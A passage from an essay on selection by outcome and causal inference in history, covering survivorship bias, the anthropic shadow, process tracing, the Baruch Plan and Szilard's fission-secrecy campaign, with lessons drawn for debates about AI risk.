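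Finding the other ninety firms would correct the impression that dismissing the technology is usually fatal, but a manager deciding what to do would also need to know what happened to firms that did not dismiss it. Suppose another 100 firms invested heavily in it, and 15 of them went bankrupt from the cost.

| | Went bankrupt | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed the technology | 10 | 90 |
| Invested heavily | 15 | 85 |

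With these invented numbers, dismissal was the safer choice, but the book's readers would conclude the opposite because it includes only the ten firms in the top left cell. Kodak belongs in the second row because it spent heavily on digital photography and still went bankrupt, though people who tell the usual story put it in the first.

The ninety survivors are hard to find because a sensible refusal makes a dull story, but in principle the author could go back and look for them. Survivorship bias is the form of selection by outcome in which finding the missing cases is impossible or nearly so, because only what survived, or what somebody recorded, can be studied. A researcher then has to use other knowledge to estimate what the missing cases were like.

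The strength of the evidence from survivors depends on how they were selected. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) describes a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has ever had a fatal heart attack. He has learned nothing about the diet, because nobody reaches 100 after a fatal heart attack, and he would have found some centenarians even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all ten had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence for the diet.

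### Risky firms and the missing failures

Jerker Denrell, whose defence of Kodak is discussed above, published a model in 2003 of how missing failures mislead managers. As Krakovsky (2004) explains, bold strategies tend to produce very good or very bad results, while conservative ones produce average results. Firms with very bad results close or change course, and information about what they tried becomes scarce, so boldness is correlated with success among the firms that remain.

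Suppose 1,000 cautious firms each earn 5 a year. Another 1,000 take a gamble that earns 20 half the time and loses 10 the other half, so they also earn 5 on average. The firms that lose money close. Anyone who surveys the survivors will find 1,000 cautious firms earning 5 and about 500 gamblers earning 20, and may conclude that gambling quadruples profits. The gamble would look just as profitable if it paid off only one time in ten, because the surviving gamblers would still earn 20, even though the average gambler would lose 7. Only about 100 gamblers would survive, but an observer who doesn't know how many started can't work out the odds from that.

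Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised them for persisting after early failures and for winning over sceptics, and it occurred to Denrell that people also need these qualities to fail spectacularly. Someone who gives up early or can't persuade investors never loses much money. When Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had studied failures, they said they hadn't, because "we're interested in success".

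Denrell's counterexample to popular advice is weaker. Business writers often tell firms to focus on one core product, and Denrell replies that Kodak and Xerox were focused too and did badly. But Kodak had also gone into copiers and drugs, so it is a poor example of focus. His argument still holds, because it needs only some focused firms to have failed, and many must have. Anyone who wants AI companies to copy the boldness of today's biggest technology firms has the same problem as the observer in the calculation, who can see the gamblers that won but not how many gambled.

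### The halo effect

Krakovsky reports that Denrell thinks missing data are at least half of the problem, and that he blames psychology for the rest. Even with equal information about two firms, people describe the same behaviour as visionary in the firm that succeeded and reckless in the firm that failed. The business professor Phil Rosenzweig calls this the halo effect in his book of that name. Observers infer from a company's good financial results that it has a strong culture, a clear strategy and good leaders.

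Outcome bias distorts people's judgment of a decision even when they already have its details, while the related halo effect distorts the details themselves. If a researcher asks the staff of 50 thriving and 50 failing companies whether their leaders have a clear vision, the staff of the thriving ones will probably say yes more often, even if the leaders are no different. Adding failures to the sample therefore isn't enough. The researcher would also need descriptions of each company from before anyone knew how it would do.

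In *Good to Great*, Collins reports searching 1,435 established companies for those that had gone from average to great results. To qualify, a company's shares had to return at least three times as much as the general market over 15 years. His team found 11 such companies, which averaged returns 6.9 times the market's, and described what they had in common. According to McKinsey's *What happened to the world's "greatest" companies?*, two other best-selling management books, *In Search of Excellence* and *Built to Last*, use the same basic method of listing great companies and inferring a formula that others can copy. Collins also examined six companies that beat the market for a time and then fell back, according to Shortform's *Good to Great Companies*, but he sorted all of these firms by how they had ended up.

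Luck alone would produce firms like these, and eleven is not a surprising number of them. Suppose that no company is better than any other, and that each one's return differs from the market's at random, typically by about 25 percentage points a year. Over 15 years, about 5% of the 1,435 companies, or roughly 75, would still beat the market by a factor of three or more, and those 75 would beat it by a factor of about five on average. Collins's further conditions, such as a long mediocre period beforehand and a leap independent of the industry, would cut that number a good deal, but letting the 15 years start at different dates for different companies would raise it.

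If most of the winners succeeded by luck, their later results should be ordinary. Two finance and management professors, Bruce Resnick and Timothy Smunt, tested this on Collins's companies. According to Wake Forest University's *Babcock professors scrutinize methodology in best-selling business book*, they concluded that Collins had not found 11 great companies by his own standard or, at the least, that such greatness does not last. A second paper, also called *Good to great*, applied the usual methods of financial economics to the same firms and found that their performance was unexceptional. The qualities Collins describes may still be good ones for a company to have, but his 11 firms are poor evidence of it because he would have found common qualities in any 11 lucky companies.

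### Wald and the returning bombers

People usually explain survivorship bias with a story from the Second World War. American bombers were returning with most of their bullet holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so the air force planned to add armour to the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald objected that the generals were looking only at planes that had come back. Planes hit in the engines had crashed, so the armour should go on the engines. Some versions add that his advice saved lives. In Outlook India's version, Britain's Royal Air Force followed it and then lost fewer planes.

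In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found very little evidence for the legend, only eight technical memoranda by Wald and two vague remarks about aircraft damage in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, a colleague in the wartime Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Neither remark names Wald. The memoranda describe no meeting with generals, and Casselman says that Wald offered no advice on what the military should do. That is nearly right, but Wald does remark at the end of the last example in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), a reprint of the memoranda from around 1943, that such results can guide the placing of armour.

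The memoranda are more useful than the legend to anyone who studies history, because Wald explains what it takes to reason about missing cases. In one example he supposes that 400 bombers attack and 359 return. Of those, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four, which makes 202 hits in all. Wald assumes that hits do not weaken a plane, so that each hit is equally dangerous, and works out from these numbers that a plane survives any one hit 85% of the time. He then compares each part's share of the hits on returning planes with its share of the plane's surface:

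chance of surviving a hit on a part = (share of hits ÷ share of surface) × 0.85

| Part | Share of surface | Hits on returning planes | Share of hits | Chance of surviving a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 39 | 19.3% | 61% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 78 | 38.6% | 95% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 31 | 15.4% | 85% |
| Everything else | 23.1% | 54 | 26.7% | 98% |

The engines make up 27% of the surface but have only 19% of the holes, because planes hit there were more likely to crash and so are missing from the count. Wald could not have learned this from the holes alone. He points out that if every hole on the returning planes were in one area, either the enemy never hit the other areas or every hit on them brought the plane down. To tell which, he needed to know how hits would be distributed across a plane, and he suggests estimating this from the area of each part or by firing dummy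 bullets at a plane.

Historians rarely have a baseline for estimating how many cases are missing from their sample. Someone who has studied ten firms that dismissed a technology and collapsed knows that the sample leaves out other firms, but not whether there were five or five hundred. More detail about the ten won't answer that, but an outside source might, such as a trade directory that listed every firm in the industry before the technology arrived.

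Wald states that all the numbers in his table are hypothetical. So are those in his last example, in which the deadliest hit is a cannon shell in the engine and the next deadliest is a machine-gun bullet in the cockpit. Outlook India presents that ranking as Wald's calculation about real aircraft. The central idea of the legend does have some support. After Casselman had written his criticism, another statistician pointed him to a note in which Wallis said that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits and that Wald's methods allowed for the missing planes. Wallis was writing decades after the event, but he was a witness. Casselman found no evidence for the legend's claims that new armour was added and losses fell.

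Chance also affected what evidence about Wald survived. While moving house around 1980, Wallis found a box of the research group's papers. He took it to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, who read everything and kept only Wald's memoranda. If the other papers recorded who had proposed what about armour, that information may be gone.

### Mistaken experts and false alarms

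People who worry about advanced AI often cite experts who dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived. Their favourite example is Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus. On 11 September 1933 he told a meeting of the British Association that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and the first reactor ran in 1942.

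A 56-word cable from that week, printed in New Zealand's Evening Star as *Marsh of Science* (1933), said experiments had proved that hopes of releasing "the mighty energy of Nature" by splitting the atom were moonshine. The journal *Nature*, in a short report from the same week quoted by the physics blog Backreaction (2011), described Rutherford's remark as a warning to people who look for sources of power in atomic transmutations. Backreaction argues that the remark was perfectly reasonable in context, because Rutherford was talking about reactions set off by a beam of protons from a new accelerator, and getting power that way is about as efficient as making antimatter for fuel. Backreaction also points to a paper by John Jenkin, a historian of science, on what Rutherford meant.

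Rutherford was right about proton beams. Both reports make his claim sound more general, and it is hard to tell from such brief summaries whether he or the reporters dropped the qualification. Szilard thought of a different method, in which each reaction releases the neutrons that cause the next, and did not find a mistake in Rutherford's reasoning about beams. The story is therefore less a lesson about foolish experts than a warning, for anyone who forecasts AI from the limits of current techniques, that a sound judgement about known methods is a poor guide to methods nobody has thought of. One case is enough to show that this can happen.

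The story does not show how often experts are wrong when they dismiss something, because dismissals that proved right are mostly forgotten. A fair list would include every dated statement by a qualified person that some technology would not work, perhaps from one journal over a fixed 20-year period, along with the predictions of success from the same source. The predictions of success matter as much as the dismissals, because if experts were wrong in 20% of their dismissals and 60% of their predictions of success, a reader should still believe a dismissal more readily.

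People who think that fears about AI are exaggerated have their own collection of alarms that came to nothing. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and they did not. In the late 1990s many people feared that computers would fail worldwide when the year changed to 2000, and very little happened. These cases belong in different groups. The starvation was avoided partly because farmers adopted better crops, which few of the alarmed had expected. Programmers, by contrast, spent years fixing the date problem, so the lack of failures might mean that the alarm was false or that it worked. Countries that spent little on repairs also had few failures, which suggests that people had exaggerated the danger, but not that there was none.

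Alarms that came true also drop off the list, because people stop calling them alarms. For example, people now treat the warnings about asbestos and cigarettes as part of the history of those products. A proper list would select warnings without regard to how they turned out and record what people did about each one.

Such a list would also need a cut-off date, and choosing the date can be a way of selecting by outcome. Geddes gives an example from the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that inflation comes under control once competing groups learn that nobody is winning. His study of Chile ended in 1961, when inflation had fallen to 10% from 84% in 1955. It soon rose again, and by the mid-1970s Chile had hyperinflation. Similarly, an alarm that looks false at the cut-off date can later prove justified. Someone who compiled false alarms in 1990 could have included global warming, since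 the UN's climate panel then expected unequivocal detection to take a decade or more.

Even a complete list of alarms might not settle an argument about precautions. If only 5% of serious alarms came true, ignoring all of them would still be a mistake when the harm was more than 20 times the cost of prevention.

### Technologies that people stopped

People who claim that nobody has ever stopped a technology are usually arguing against trying to slow AI. They tend to think of technologies in use around them, which are the ones that survived. Technologies that researchers abandoned, or that governments banned before they had any users, are much harder to think of. The claim is universal, so a single clear exception refutes it. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. Many countries forbid human cloning, and nobody has credibly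 shown that a cloned child exists.

A defender can answer that somebody may still build these things, and that governments have cheated on such bans before. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty against such weapons. This is a fair point about secrecy, but it weakens the claim from "nobody stops a technology" to "nobody stops a technology everywhere and for ever". The weaker version gives little guidance on AI, because many people who want restraint would be satisfied with a ten-year delay.

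Collections of restrained technologies have the opposite fault. They include cases such as blinding lasers and human cloning because restraint succeeded, and leave out attempts that failed. For example, a church council forbade Christians to use crossbows against one another in 1139, but they went on using them. Some of the successes may also owe little to restraint, since few armies badly needed blinding lasers and few parents want a clone. If most successes involve things that hardly anyone wanted, they are weak evidence about AI, which many companies and governments want very much.

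| Claim | Cases people cite | Cases missing | List that would test the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts wrongly dismiss new technologies | Rutherford | Dismissals that proved right | All expert forecasts, for and against, in a fixed source and period |
| Alarms prove false | Famine, the year 2000 | Alarms that came true or prompted a repair | All serious warnings from a fixed period, with the response to each |
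| Nobody stops a technology | Technologies in wide use | Technologies that people banned or dropped early | All technologies that researchers thought feasible at a given date |
| People can restrain a technology | Blinding lasers, cloning | Attempts at restraint that failed | All serious attempts, with the demand for each technology and how long restraint lasted |

Nobody could complete any of these lists, and the third is the hardest because researchers never write down many of their feasible ideas. But even a rough list of 30 attempts at restraint, compiled without first checking how they ended, would be more useful than a list of 100 successes.

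### Catastrophes that leave no observers

A list of alarms that came true can never include one about human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it. This is an extreme case of survivorship bias, and it seems to undermine the argument that people will survive future threats because they have survived every past one.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, applied the idea of survivorship bias to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Scientists estimate the danger from these events by how often they have happened. But observers can exist only on planets where no such event killed everyone, so their records will contain too few of the deadly ones. They conclude that people systematically underestimate such risks. They call the histories that nobody could have observed the "anthropic shadow".

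Thomas reconstructs their main example. Suppose that in each period a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening, and that life has a 10% chance of surviving one. Each period then has a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption that life survives, and a 45% chance of extinction. Survivors will on average find eruptions in only 0.05/0.55, or one in 11, of their past periods, while the true rate is one in two, 5.5 times higher. Survivors who simply trusted their geological record would therefore seem to be making a serious mistake.

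Thomas argues that they would not be, and his reply has three steps:

- The long survival of life is itself evidence that eruptions are rare.
- Given that life has survived, a particular number of past eruptions is evidence that the true rate is higher than the observed one.
- The two effects cancel, so the observed rate is a good estimate after all.

In his view, Ćirković and colleagues focus on the second effect and neglect the first. Suppose a scientist, Jack, knows that life has survived 11 periods with exactly one eruption, and wants to compare a true rate of one in two with a true rate of one in 11.

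| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 1 in 2 | Probability if the rate is 1 in 11 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | Favours the low rate by 281 to 1 |
| One eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 9.9% | Favours the high rate by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | Favours the low rate by 72 to 1 |

The second row shows a real anthropic shadow, but it matters far less than the fact that worlds with frequent deadly eruptions hardly ever last for 11 periods. The final odds of 72 to 1 are exactly what Jack would get from a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses, when nobody's life depended on the result.

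Jack's survival can teach him something even though he could not have observed anything else. Thomas compares him to a woman who fishes with a net whose holes are six inches wide. She catches no small fish, but she can't infer from this that the pond has none, because the net could not have held them. If she knew that somebody had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, however, the wide holes would be excellent evidence that the pond had no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so what she can infer depends on her whole evidence. Jack's whole evidence includes the fact that life has lasted long enough to produce him.

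Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth from a planet where life runs no risk of extinction. She would have existed whether or not life on Earth had died out, so no anthropic shadow affects her, and she can learn from life's survival there in the ordinary way. Jack and Jill know the same facts about both planets. Jack's only extra knowledge is that he is Jack, and it is hard to see how this could bear on the rate of eruptions. So if Jill should trust the record, Jack should too.

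The reply is weakest on a disputed question, what people should believe before they know who they are. Suppose Jill does not yet know which person in the universe she is, and thinks it equally likely that there are 10 people or 100. On learning that she is Jill, she might reason that this was ten times more probable with 10 people than with 100. Eruptions reduce the number of people who will ever live, so this reasoning would distort her estimate of the eruption rate, even on Mars. Thomas answers that people should not need a theory of this strange situation before they can reason in the ordinary way about coins and chances. That is persuasive as practical advice, but it does not refute people who accept Jill's reasoning, and he expects the point to remain controversial.

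The disagreement greatly affects estimates of natural risk. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated the yearly chance that natural causes would end the human species, which is about 200,000 years old. By the simple method, our survival is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk is one in 100 million than if it is seven in 100,000. They worried that a species might need a very long time to produce anyone able to study its past, in which case a long past would be little evidence of low risk. In the extreme version, where humans needed the full 200,000 years, their corrected method treats our survival as no evidence of low risk. Thomas objects that their method takes as background the fact that humans lasted long enough to become observers, when that fact is strong evidence of low risk. Counting it as evidence brings the ratio back to about a million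 to one.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on a discussion site for effective altruists, also concludes that the simple approach to estimating catastrophic risk is probably fine. Its author admits a high chance of having missed something, because so many clever people accept the original argument. Thomas's case seems stronger, mainly because of Jill.

If he is right, humanity's survival of every technology so far is real evidence about risk, and its strength depends on the number of years survived. Humans have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years. If the yearly risk of extinction had been 5%, the chance of surviving that long would have been under 2%, so survival is strong evidence against a risk that high. At 1% a year, the chance would have been about 45%, so survival is only weak evidence against it. Capable AI agents have existed for perhaps three years, and even a 20% yearly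 risk of catastrophe would leave a 51% chance of three years without one.

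## What a single case can show about causes

A fair list of cases can show how often something happens, but most people who cite history in arguments about AI have one case and claim to know why it ended as it did. Researchers normally test such a claim by comparing what happens with and without the supposed cause, as a drug trial does with two groups of patients. Nobody can rerun 1946 with a better plan for controlling the atomic bomb, or 1975 with a bolder strategy at Kodak, to make the same comparison.

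We cannot rerun history to test a cause, and other cases are a poor substitute because they differ in many ways at once. Governments agreed to ban chemical weapons in 1993, but by then the Cold War was over, and armies valued atomic bombs far more than gas. We cannot tell from comparing the two weapons which difference mattered. Chance makes causes even harder to identify. In his history of the bomb, Ord (2022) warns that developing such a technology is partly random, with "no guarantee it would turn out the same way twice".

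An outcome may also have had several causes, any of which could have been enough to produce it. Suppose a treaty faces four independent obstacles, each of which alone would block it 70% of the time. Its chance of getting past all four is 0.3⁴, which is less than 1%. Removing any one obstacle raises that chance only to 2.7%. Historians could find plenty of evidence that each obstacle mattered, and someone who read about only one would think it was the cause and expect a new treaty without it to succeed.

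Anyone who draws a practical lesson from a case relies on a counterfactual, whether or not they state it. "Kodak should have moved faster" is useful advice only if a faster Kodak would have done better. Some counterfactuals are much easier to judge than others. If Thiokol's managers had stood by their engineers, Challenger would almost certainly not have launched that morning, because a senior Marshall manager had said that he would not go against Thiokol's recommendation. That judgment involves only one step, whereas judging whether Kodak would have survived if it had sold its digital camera in 1975 means guessing at 37 years of events.

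### Four tests for a cause

Researchers who study a single case can use process tracing as a partial substitute for comparison. They ask what traces each rival explanation should have left in the record, such as letters, minutes, orders and dates, and then look for them. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted these searches into four tests in 1997. An article in the Spring 2014 issue of *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* notes that the scheme draws informally on Bayesian logic, so each test amounts to a likelihood ratio.

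Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that a treaty failed because one leader had decided in advance to refuse any inspections. A historian looks for a written order to that effect. Leaders seldom put such things on paper and many papers disappear, so the chance of finding an order might be only 20% even if the explanation is right. If it is wrong, the chance would be much lower, say 2%.

If the historian finds the order, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.02, or 10. The odds rise from 1 to 3 to 10 to 3, which raises the probability from 25% to about 77%. If the historian does not find it, the ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.98, or 0.82, and the probability falls only to about 21%. The table gives invented probabilities for each of the four tests, always starting from 25%.

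| Test | Chance of the trace if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if found | Belief if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 33% | 18% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 39% | 3% |
| Smoking gun | 0.2 | 0.02 | 77% | 21% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 94% | 2% |

The written order is a smoking gun. Finding it strongly supports the claim, but its absence means little, because a historian would fail to find it four times in five even if the claim were true. A claim must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing gives it little support. A murderer must have been in town, for example, but so were many innocent people. Doubly decisive evidence would settle the matter whether or not it was found, but it is rare.

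The political scientist James Mahoney points out that hoop and smoking-gun tests become straw-in-the-wind tests when there is considerable doubt about them. If the order might be a forgery, or if the leader often signed orders he did not mean, the 0.02 might be 0.15 instead. Finding the order would then raise belief only from 25% to 31%.

People also tend to set these probabilities after seeing the evidence. Fischhoff's students found facts more relevant when they fitted the reported ending, and a historian who already favours an explanation will likewise overrate its traces. It helps to write down both probabilities before opening the archive, and to list the rival explanations first, because the probability of a trace if the claim is false depends on what else might have produced it.

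### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and for several months its officials seriously considered giving them up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) reconstruct this episode in *International Control of Powerful Technology* and ask what it can teach people who want to govern other dangerous technologies.

A group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted the first version, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, for the State Department that March. Its members thought inspections alone could not stop a country from building bombs. They proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium and other fissionable raw materials and run every dangerous plant. It would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over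 its bombs in stages.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the proposal to the United Nations. Baruch changed it to remove the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threaten violators with swift punishment. His version also left mining and refining to private companies, and it began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the Americans would have given up much. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, calls enforcement his one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe give more weight to the survey, which they call a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have learned what the Soviets had and then walked away.

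Baruch presented the plan in June. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty, keep the veto and punish violators under their own laws. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

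People have drawn different lessons from this. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes, among other things, that international agreements are hard to reach, especially with dictatorships. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Hatz writes that Boudreaux and colleagues blame the terms, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to cement American dominance.

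Each of these lessons implies a counterfactual. The first implies that a democratic Soviet Union would probably have signed, the second that Stalin might have signed a plan that left him more control at home, and the third that he might have signed one with equal terms. If several causes were each enough to block the plan, all three counterfactuals are false, even though all three factors were real.

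#### Soviet interests

One explanation is that Stalin would have rejected any plan that kept him from building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he committed himself fully to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, did not seem to fear an arms race, and opposed letting foreigners into the country to inspect anything. The explanation would be hard to sustain without this evidence, so it passes its hoop tests. But a leader willing to accept a fair plan would also have kept working on a bomb until he had a treaty, just as the Americans kept making bombs during the talks.

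The most striking evidence is a statement by Gromyko that resembles a confession. Blatter's *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously* lists confessions, along with smoking guns, as a typical basis for causal claims about a single case. Zaidi and Dafoe report that some forty years later, he said he had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on building a Soviet bomb. But Gromyko was remembering long after the outcome, and he added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. On that account, Stalin's refusal depended partly on what he expected of the Americans, so the same testimony supports an explanation that blames both sides.

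Documents from the time are better evidence. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes a set of Soviet papers showing that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. But according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, most of the documents concern the last three months of 1946. Baruch had presented his terms in June, so the papers show what Stalin thought of that plan, but much less about how he would have received a milder one. An order from early 1946 to refuse inspections on any terms would come much closer to proving that he would have rejected a milder plan too.

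#### The veto terms

Baruch concentrated on abolishing the veto and Gromyko insisted on keeping it, so the veto could have been the main obstacle to agreement. If it was, Soviet objections should have centred on it. But the first detailed attack on the plan in the Soviet press, in *Pravda*, focused on the plan's stages and asked why the Americans could go on making bombs for most of the process.

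American critics also thought the veto made no practical difference. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, argued that if any country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act, even to declare war, whatever the voting rules. The veto explanation narrowly passes its hoop test, because Soviet officials saw the Security Council as dominated by the United States and its allies and may have valued the veto as protection. But without the veto clause, Stalin would still have faced the stages and the survey.

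#### Secrecy

Much of the American public believed that the bomb depended on a single "atomic secret" that the Soviets might steal. Scientists kept explaining, with little success, that the basic science was public and the hard part was industrial. Many officials also expected the American monopoly to last for years, which gave them little reason to bargain it away. In 1948, a year before the first Soviet test, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that Soviet industry compared to American industry like an oxcart to an automobile.

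Groves's mistake is well documented, but it is less clear that the mistake caused the failure. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, advised the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years, so better estimates had reached the top of the government. In late 1945 the secretary of state adopted a modified version of Bush's plan for international control. Historians also disagree about how much the discovery of Soviet spies affected American policy.

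#### Domestic politics

Truman appointed Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the earlier report and wrote his own version. The scientists who supported international control spent much of 1946 lobbying over a domestic law on atomic energy. A participant's own statement of his motive is close to conclusive evidence, but only for the claim that American politics and Baruch's vanity changed the plan.

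The plan in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report might still have failed if it had been left unchanged. It also let the Americans keep making bombs until the new authority existed, and it required that authority to run dangerous plants in the Soviet Union. Los Alamos National Laboratory points out that the plan also depended on cooperation between the two countries.

#### Was the failure overdetermined?

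Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think that better-informed and better-organised policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, because any plan with stages gives one side an advantage early on. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have exposed Soviet facilities to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe call the changes that might have made a difference "distant counterfactuals". These include Stalin dying in autumn 1945, fewer conflicts between the two countries in Europe and Asia, equal military power, leaders who looked much further ahead, and an American strike that stopped the Soviet programme.

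This seems the best reading of the evidence, but it is also the one that hindsight favours. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report's drafters apparently believed that their plan could work. Zaidi and Dafoe count the whole period as a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the result. They therefore recommend learning from how officials formed beliefs and made decisions at each stage instead of relying mainly on the ending. They also caution that they had much less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side than for the American one, so the record is thinnest for the explanation that depends most on Stalin's intentions.

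Zaidi and Dafoe's account counts strongly against one popular version of the Baruch Plan story. *You need to know about the Baruch plan*, the LessWrong version of Signore Galilei's post, reports that the two sides haggled until 1949, when the Soviet test ended the chance of a central authority. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American government had given up whatever hope it had by mid-1946 and was negotiating only for propaganda. If so, the chance ended three years before the test, and the story is poor support for the lesson that countries can agree only until a rival gets the weapon.

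### Szilard's secrecy campaign

Counterfactuals are easier to judge in a smaller case, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard's attempt to keep nuclear fission research secret. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and had the British government keep his patent on it secret. After he heard in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, he tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing.

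In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published an investigation by the researcher Katja Grace into whether Szilard had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced its risks. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), he made several important predictions that came true. But it is unclear whether he meant his patent to keep the idea secret or to interest the military, and it did neither. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary", told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that the patent assumed a kind of reaction that nobody had yet found, so the British had good reason to ignore it.

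#### Why the French published

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses letters, cables and interviews to follow the campaign. In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might later send a cable asking him to hold back results. No cable came for weeks, and Joliot's team published the discovery that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full proposal. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did a rival American group in Washington.

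Joliot refused. His team believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep the agreement, and feared losing credit and money for work on nuclear power. They had also read a mistaken news report implying that the Washington group had already announced the same result. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, above the true figure of about 2.5.

Weart thinks the campaign came "within an inch of success". He suggests that the French might have found the plan more plausible if Enrico Fermi, Niels Bohr or a leading American had written to them, since as far as they knew only two refugees were behind it. Bohr had already drafted a letter to his own institute in Denmark supporting the plan, so a similar letter to Paris would have been only a small change from what happened. But Joliot had several reasons to refuse, and a letter from Bohr would have addressed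 only some of them.

After the paper appeared, Georg Joos wrote to the German education ministry about uranium. Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth independently wrote to the German War Office, and in Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government. Three separate approaches to governments at about the same time would be a surprising coincidence if the paper had not prompted them, so it is probably why these programmes started when they did. It is harder to know how much later they would have started without it, because physicists everywhere already knew about fission.

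Szilard kept trying, and by June 1940 American physicists had agreed to let a committee under Gregory Breit review their papers on fission before publication. The case therefore contains its own comparison, because much the same people made much the same request in 1939 and 1940 and received different answers. The physicist Ernest Lawrence wrote to Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Lawrence gave this reason at the time, so his letter is strong evidence that the war mattered. But the 1940 scheme also had the backing of a National Academy of Sciences committee and needed agreement only from Americans, so the comparison cannot show that war alone was enough.

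#### The secret that might have changed the war

Weart makes a bolder claim about a result that did stay secret. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, and Fermi reluctantly kept the figure secret. German physicists tested graphite, a form of carbon, and decided that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart writes that if Fermi's figure had been published, the course of the Second World War "might conceivably have been changed".

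This assumes that the Germans abandoned graphite because of a mistake that Fermi's figure would have corrected. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, gives the usual account, that Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly in January 1941 and the Germans dropped it as a result. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) checked that account against German reports and modern calculations.

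Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist on the German project, said in 1967 that Bothe had left air between his graphite blocks. Park and colleagues calculated that just 1% of air would have raised the absorption from 7.7 to 17.7 millibarns. Bothe's own data give 7.7 after correction for a faulty constant that both the Germans and the Americans used, and the boron and cadmium in his graphite account for that figure without any air. Heisenberg's explanation therefore fails a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to remain viable.

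Bothe wrongly dismissed the possibility that his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. But Wilhelm Hanle found the boron a few months later, and the German army's review in February 1942 acknowledged the impurity. The army still rejected graphite because it thought producing purer carbon was practically impossible. Petroleum coke is the raw material of good graphite, and the Americans succeeded after finding an unusually pure supply in Pennsylvania, while Germany was short of coke even for making steel.

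If Park and colleagues are right, the Germans could have learned from Fermi's figure that pure graphite would work, but not how to get any. This would weaken Weart's counterfactual but not refute it. In 1947 a manager at Siemens, which made the German graphite, claimed that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. Weart also thought that the figure might have redirected work in Britain and the Soviet Union, where the shortages were different.

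#### Einstein's letter

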